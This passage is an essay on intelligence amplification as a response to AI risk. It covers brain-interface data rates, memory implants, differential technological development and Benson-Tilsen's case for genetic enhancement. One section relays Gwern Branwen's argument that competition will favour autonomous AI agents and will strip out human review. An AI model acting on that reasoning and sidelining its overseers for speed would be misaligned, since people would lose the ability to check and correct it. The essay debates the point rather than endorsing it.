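Academic groups have concentrated on speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a brain interface that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with roughly one word in four wrong. The interface in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) got 97.5% of words right for a man with motor neurone disease, who conversed at about 32 words a minute.

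For comparison, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that healthy people's behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in roughly a billion. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests.

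| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Vinge's figure for a link into the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |
| Vinge's figure for a useful link for stroke victims | 100 |
| Human behaviour, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | about 10 |
| Neuralink's first participant, moving a cursor | 8 |
| Speech implant at 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| Speech implant at 32 words a minute | about 3 |

Both speech figures assume 1 bit per character and don't subtract errors. Vinge set his threshold for a useful medical device much too high, since people benefit from implants that carry less than a tenth of it. The comparison is discouraging for IA because, if people produce only about 10 bits per second by any means, the best implants are already close to the limit and a better one would mainly match a keyboard. Zheng and Meister say Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant.

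Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, object that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out most of the information the nervous system uses to control the body. Electrodes can pick up more than that. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported over 200 bits per second by using signals from a sheep's auditory cortex to identify the tones researchers were playing to it. But those signals carried only what the sheep was hearing. To count as IA, the extra data would have to carry something the person is thinking, or reach the person in a form they can think with, and nobody has demonstrated that at high speed.

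Some developers hope to build brain interfaces without electrodes. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million, partly from OpenAI. It aims to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without placing an implant in the brain tissue. At its launch it presented a research programme but did not report a measured data rate in people.

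### Restoring function and raising intelligence

Medical trials of brain implants measure how much of a lost ability comes back, so a good result does not mean that the method can take anyone past the normal level. An implant that lets a man with motor neurone disease talk to his family at 32 words a minute is a great success, but it would slow down a healthy person, who speaks at around 160.

In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, the science journalist John Horgan pointed out that implanting electrodes in the brain requires drilling holes in the skull, which risks infection and brain damage. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person would need a large benefit in return, and a phone already provides search, calculation and access to an AI.

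Medicine comes closest to IA in its work on memory. Horgan described work at the University of Southern California on chips that imitate the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. Theodore Berger, who led the work, had suggested that such chips might one day let people upload expertise instantly. A decade later, Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested a related method on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place. Stimulation based on each patient's own patterns of activity improved their scores on memory tests by about 35%. This is a real improvement in a mental ability, but it was shown only in a small group of patients on simple tasks, and it is very far from uploading expertise or improving reasoning.

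### Whether competition removes the person

If the interface cannot make the person much faster, the person becomes the slow part of the team. Suppose a job takes a machine nine hours and its human reviewer one. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its share falls to 54 minutes, and removing the review would save more than half of the total time instead of a tenth. Something similar is happening in programming, where Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the next bottleneck.

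In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition will favour autonomous AI over tools that only advise people. In his view, agents are faster and cheaper because they need not wait for approval. They are also more capable, because the skills an agent learns for choosing actions help it decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to use. On this view, keeping a person in charge makes the system slower and less intelligent. The argument is a more detailed version of Vinge's own claim that competition favours unrestricted machines.

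The best reply is that tools and agents suit different work. Much of a modern AI's ability comes from training a large model to make predictions, and that model need not act on its own. An agent is a fairly thin layer added to the model, and people can use the model without that layer. They can therefore have access to the same intelligence as agents, and can leave routine work to agents while keeping the decisions where human judgement is worth the delay.

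This reply works against the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but it is weaker against the argument from speed. If the agent is only a thin layer over the tool, a competitor can easily add it and remove the person. Doing so makes sense if the person's corrections are worth less than the time they take. Google's engineers evidently thought that stopping four of six changes was worth the time spent on review. In mathematics, where a computer can check the result, the case for waiting for a person is already much weaker. Customers or the law may still require human approval where mistakes are serious, but approval from a person who can no longer assess the work adds delay without much safety.

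## Whether to speed up amplification ahead of AI

Vinge called for more research on IA, but he did not ask anyone to slow AI down. Some later writers on AI risk want amplification to come first, so that smarter people can deal with AI. Most of them mean biological enhancement rather than better interfaces.

### Choosing which technology comes first

The debate relies on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined in *Existential Risks*. Like Vinge, Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a commercially valuable technology. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines and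 sensors developed sooner and biological weapons as late as possible.

In the paper that gave this debate its main concept, Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing intelligence augmentation "as vigorously as possible", because smarter people could handle many kinds of threat. But he also wanted machine superintelligence early. He argued that people would eventually face its dangers anyway, and that it could help them with other threats such as nanotechnology. So he did not recommend holding AI back until people are smarter.

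In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge, calling this "differential intellectual progress". It means that knowledge of how to make AI safe should grow faster than the ability to build it.

Bostrom kept his principle in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it does not settle whether amplification should be sped up or slowed down. A university seminar's map of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists slowing cognitive enhancement as a policy to consider, alongside slowing machine superintelligence. Bostrom did see a reason to speed up enhancement, which is that smarter people should be better at the foresight needed to control a superintelligence. Engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superintelligence.

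### When smarter people help

Smarter people could speed up the development of dangerous AI as well as work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The case for speeding up amplification depends heavily on how much it would speed up each.

Suppose unaligned AI is due in year *A* and a solution to alignment in year *S*. Amplification arrives in year *t*, before either of them. From then on, AI research goes *a* times as fast and alignment research *s* times as fast. The remaining AI work takes (*A* − *t*)/*a* years and the remaining alignment work takes (*S* − *t*)/*s*, so alignment comes first only if

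*s*/*a* > (*S* − *t*)/(*A* − *t*).

Suppose amplification arrives in year 10, and that without it AI would arrive in year 20 and alignment would be solved in year 30. In year 10, alignment has 20 years of work left and AI has 10, so amplification must speed up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research for alignment to be solved first. If it doubles the speed of both, AI arrives in year 15 and alignment is solved in year 20, so amplification has only brought the disaster forward by five years.

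If amplification arrives in year 15, the required ratio rises from 2 to 3. If it arrives in year 10 and people also delay AI by five years, the ratio falls to 1.33. A delay of more than ten years would be enough without amplification. The case for amplification is therefore strongest if alignment is so far off that no realistic delay would be long enough.

The example leaves out that AI progress also depends on hardware, which smarter researchers may not speed up much, and that smarter people might decide not to build dangerous AI.

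### AI first or amplification first

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superhuman AI. In a 2008 book chapter, he explained why he worked on AI rather than enhancement. Vinge had thought building on the human brain would give IA a head start. Yudkowsky compared enhancing the brain to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. Scaling up the bird would require understanding flight, and an engineer who understood flight could build the plane. He also thought a heavily enhanced person might go insane or be creative enough to build a dangerous AI.

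The computer engineer Wei Dai (2011) quoted the conclusion of Yudkowsky's chapter while discussing his own essay, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*. Yudkowsky reasoned that working on safe AI in the meantime does no harm even if AI is far harder than enhancement, but that waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI is easier.

Dai replied that work on safe AI could do harm if dangerous AI is about as hard to achieve as intelligence enhancement and safe AI is much harder. The work would then take resources away from enhancement, and the people doing it might leak ideas to careless builders or build something dangerous by mistake.

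Dai suspected that people are "just barely smart enough" to build a dangerous superintelligence, and thought it would be a surprising coincidence if the same ability were enough to build a safe one. He preferred to produce more geniuses, by cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay AI until they grew up. A commenter objected that knowledge accumulates, so people of unchanged ability can invent windmills in one era and space shuttles in another. So Dai's claim is plausible if it means that people won't learn to build a safe superintelligence before somebody builds a dangerous one, but much less plausible if it means they never could.

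Dai also guessed that the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. People of low ability can't build one, and extremely capable people would know how to avoid it. If he was right, a small amount of amplification could be worse than none, because it would enable more people to build dangerous AI without enabling them to build safe AI.

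Muehlhauser, who by 2013 was running MIRI, was more doubtful. He considered five ways in which amplification might matter:

- Safe AI might be too hard for anyone now alive. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably manage it in 50 to 150 years if they were not in a race, and that they were short of rationality and philosophical skill more than IQ.
- Smarter people might be more likely to see the danger. He wasn't convinced, because he did not know whether rationality keeps improving above an IQ of about 140.
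- Safety researchers could keep the technology to themselves, but he expected that to be very hard.
- Designers' understanding might come to matter more in AI development, and hardware less, though probably not by enough to change the outcome.
- Widespread amplification would speed up the economy and science in general. This worried him most, because he leaned towards thinking that a slower-growing world has a better chance of getting AI right.

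Yudkowsky has since become much keener on enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025), on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, reports that he now suggests it as a main way to avoid extinction by AI, perhaps the main one, once people have delayed AI for a while. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, with enhancement as one possible use of the time. In 2008, with no halt in prospect, enhanced people would have had to arrive before AI. A halt would remove that problem for as long as it held.

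The view of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to Vinge's original idea. In essays since 2023 he has argued for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. He also hopes people will work ever more closely with AI, eventually through brain-computer interfaces, because the machine decides less alone if a person gives feedback at each step. This depends on people keeping up with the machine. The low data rates of brain interfaces and the recent experience of mathematicians make that doubtful.

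### Benson-Tilsen's case for genetic enhancement

Benson-Tilsen has developed the argument for amplification furthest. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that alignment is extremely difficult and nowhere near being solved in time. He now works on reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) wants there to be many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That is equivalent to an IQ of 205 on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive has. He thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that today's population can't solve in the few decades available.

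He compares a wide range of methods and dismisses the kind Vinge emphasised. He calls software that extends a person's mind "weaksauce", and says the same of ordinary brain-computer interfaces.

| Method | Gain Benson-Tilsen expects | Main obstacles he sees |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic change before birth | At least 3.3 standard deviations | Preparing a cell that can develop into a healthy child |
| Gene editing in adult brains | 2 to 3 standard deviations at best | Reaching enough cells, damage to DNA, and brain development that is already over |
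| Electrodes linking distant parts of one brain | Possibly large | Probably needs over a million connections, against fewer than 10,000 in implants at the time |
| Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | Not limited by the size of the skull | Poorly understood neurons, distorted values, and a risk of producing dangerous AI on the way |
| Software and other aids to thinking | Small | Nobody understands human thinking well enough to improve it reliably |

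Benson-Tilsen favours genetic methods because researchers can compare the genes and test scores of people who already exist. For an adult treatment, they would have to try each idea on volunteers and wait. He also expects evolution to have already made most of the easy improvements that have no disadvantages, so a change that makes people smarter must usually either have a disadvantage or be one that evolution couldn't reach. Some of the old disadvantages, such as a brain that needs more energy, hardly matter to people with plenty of food.

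Benson-Tilsen's estimate starts from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. He cites one that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is a little more than a third. If a laboratory could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on that score, he expects that the child's IQ would be more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points, above average.

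That is less than half of his target. If enhanced children varied as much as other people do, roughly one in 9,000 would reach seven standard deviations, so the plan needs either better scores or a great many children. The estimate also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the range researchers have observed. That assumption is untested because nobody has ever had a genome ten standard deviations from the mean.

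### What laboratories and clinics can do

Companies already screen embryos with polygenic scores so parents can choose one with a lower risk of disease. They could use the same method to select for intelligence, but with far smaller effects than Benson-Tilsen wants. One couple's embryos have about half the genetic variation of the population. With a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ, a child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an IQ about 5 or 6 points above the average expected for all ten. The real gain would probably be smaller, because such scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

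Larger gains would need repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory or a very large number of edits, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to alter a single gene, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

A cell with the right genome also needs the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that help determine which genes are active. Sperm and eggs acquire theirs as they form, and an embryo with the wrong ones may not develop properly. In 2024, Benson-Tilsen called getting these marks right the main bottleneck. In a discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years.

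### Whether enhanced people would make AI safer

In his November 2025 essay, Benson-Tilsen applies a "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be odd if the present level of intelligence happened to be the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce the risk. But anyone who expects amplification to help AI builders more than alignment researchers can reject the first premise, because a less intelligent population would take longer to build dangerous AI and so might well be safer.

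His argument about ideas is better, and it resembles Bostrom's. A good outcome takes much more skill to reach than a bad one. People who just want powerful AI can try again after each failure, but people trying to make superhuman AI safe may not get a second attempt after a serious mistake. Extra thinking should therefore help the people working on safety more.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that millions of geniuses would cure diseases and create wealth, leaving less reason to gamble on AI. He expects smarter researchers to see the danger more clearly and to be harder for AI companies to dismiss. A commenter on the second essay offered some evidence against this last hope, pointing out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question that he was still thinking through. He could answer that people far above that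 level will behave differently, but nobody has yet observed such people.

Benson-Tilsen's second essay, from January 2026, lists every reason he could think of why amplification might make AI more dangerous. He considers many of them false or misleading but takes some seriously.

He separates large-scale AI development, which applies enormous computing power to proven ideas, from blue-sky research into new ways of building minds. Very smart people would speed up blue-sky research most, because it depends on difficult ideas. It is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a data centre but not a few people working on a theory with ordinary computers. Amplification would help regulation much less, because regulation depends on persuasion and negotiation by politicians and voters who are already alive and mostly won't be enhanced.

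Extra intelligence may also help alignment research less than it helps AI development. An AI engineer can test an idea on an existing system, combine it with other ideas and share the work among many people. In alignment, Benson-Tilsen writes, the most important problems mostly appear only in machines that nobody has built, and researchers often have to understand all the earlier failures before they can contribute. A large number of moderately enhanced people would therefore help AI development, but alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary ones. That explains why he aims for extraordinary intelligence, but a technology that achieves it would probably also produce many more moderately enhanced people.

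He also assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, because he thinks restricting it would be wrong and largely unworkable. This partly addresses Vinge's worry about an elite. But careless AI builders would benefit too, and nobody could reserve the technology for safety research.

These arguments leave it unclear whether *s*/*a* would even be above 1. The claim that alignment needs more foresight suggests it would, but the claim that AI research can put many more people to work suggests the opposite. Nobody has measured either effect.

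### Whether enhanced children would grow up in time

Benson-Tilsen (2026) proposed amplification as a cause for charitable funding in *New cause area*, posted on a forum for effective altruists. One reader objected that a child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, and that AI might arrive within 15. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 years might be enough, since he believed the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions by about 20. He also estimated that developing the technology would take 5 to 10 years, so if work had begun in earnest in 2026, the first enhanced researchers would start 20 to 30 years later, between about 2046 and 2056.

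Even that may be too optimistic. A commenter on the January essay expected that no one would allow stronger changes until at least one lightly modified generation had reached adulthood in good health, and guessed the whole process would take about 50 years.

Benson-Tilsen largely accepts that enhancement will do little if AI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that it will, and that enhancement is worth speeding up even for people who expect AI fairly soon. Suppose that each year, if dangerous AI hasn't yet arrived, there is a 5% chance that it will. The chance of getting through 40 years without it is then about 13%, and for 50 years it is about 8%. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, bringing that forward to year 40 prevents disaster in about 5% of cases. With a 10% chance each year, the figure is about 1%.

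The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the enhanced people succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the benefit would fall to about 1% and 0.2%. That could still be worth a lot of money when human extinction is at stake. AI has advanced considerably since he made the argument in March 2026, so his doubts about short timelines are harder to share. However, AI agents' weakness at inventing new training methods still supports those doubts.

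Other readers objected to the project itself. Some said that even discussing it links the movement to eugenics and drives people away. One feared that a country which adopted enhancement would see its neighbours as inferior. Another pointed out that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that lead removal sounds like an excellent use of money, but it does little to produce more people of extremely high intelligence, which is what he wants. He roughly estimates that 45% of the public accept genetic selection to prevent disease and 30% accept it to raise intelligence.

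Another difficulty is that children can't consent to being born to solve a problem for their elders. Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers includes parents who enlist their children in a cause. He wants to keep his motive of reducing AI risk separate from what the technology offers families, which is mainly healthier children and the freedom to choose. He doesn't want anyone to push the children into alignment research, so some of them may well choose to work for AI companies.

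In the 5% example, AI arrives before year 40 in about 87% of cases, whether or not anyone speeds up enhancement. Benson-Tilsen therefore gives top priority to pausing AI development and sees enhancement as what should make the pause worthwhile. The pause would have to last for decades to give the first enhanced children time to grow up, and unenhanced people would have to negotiate and enforce it.
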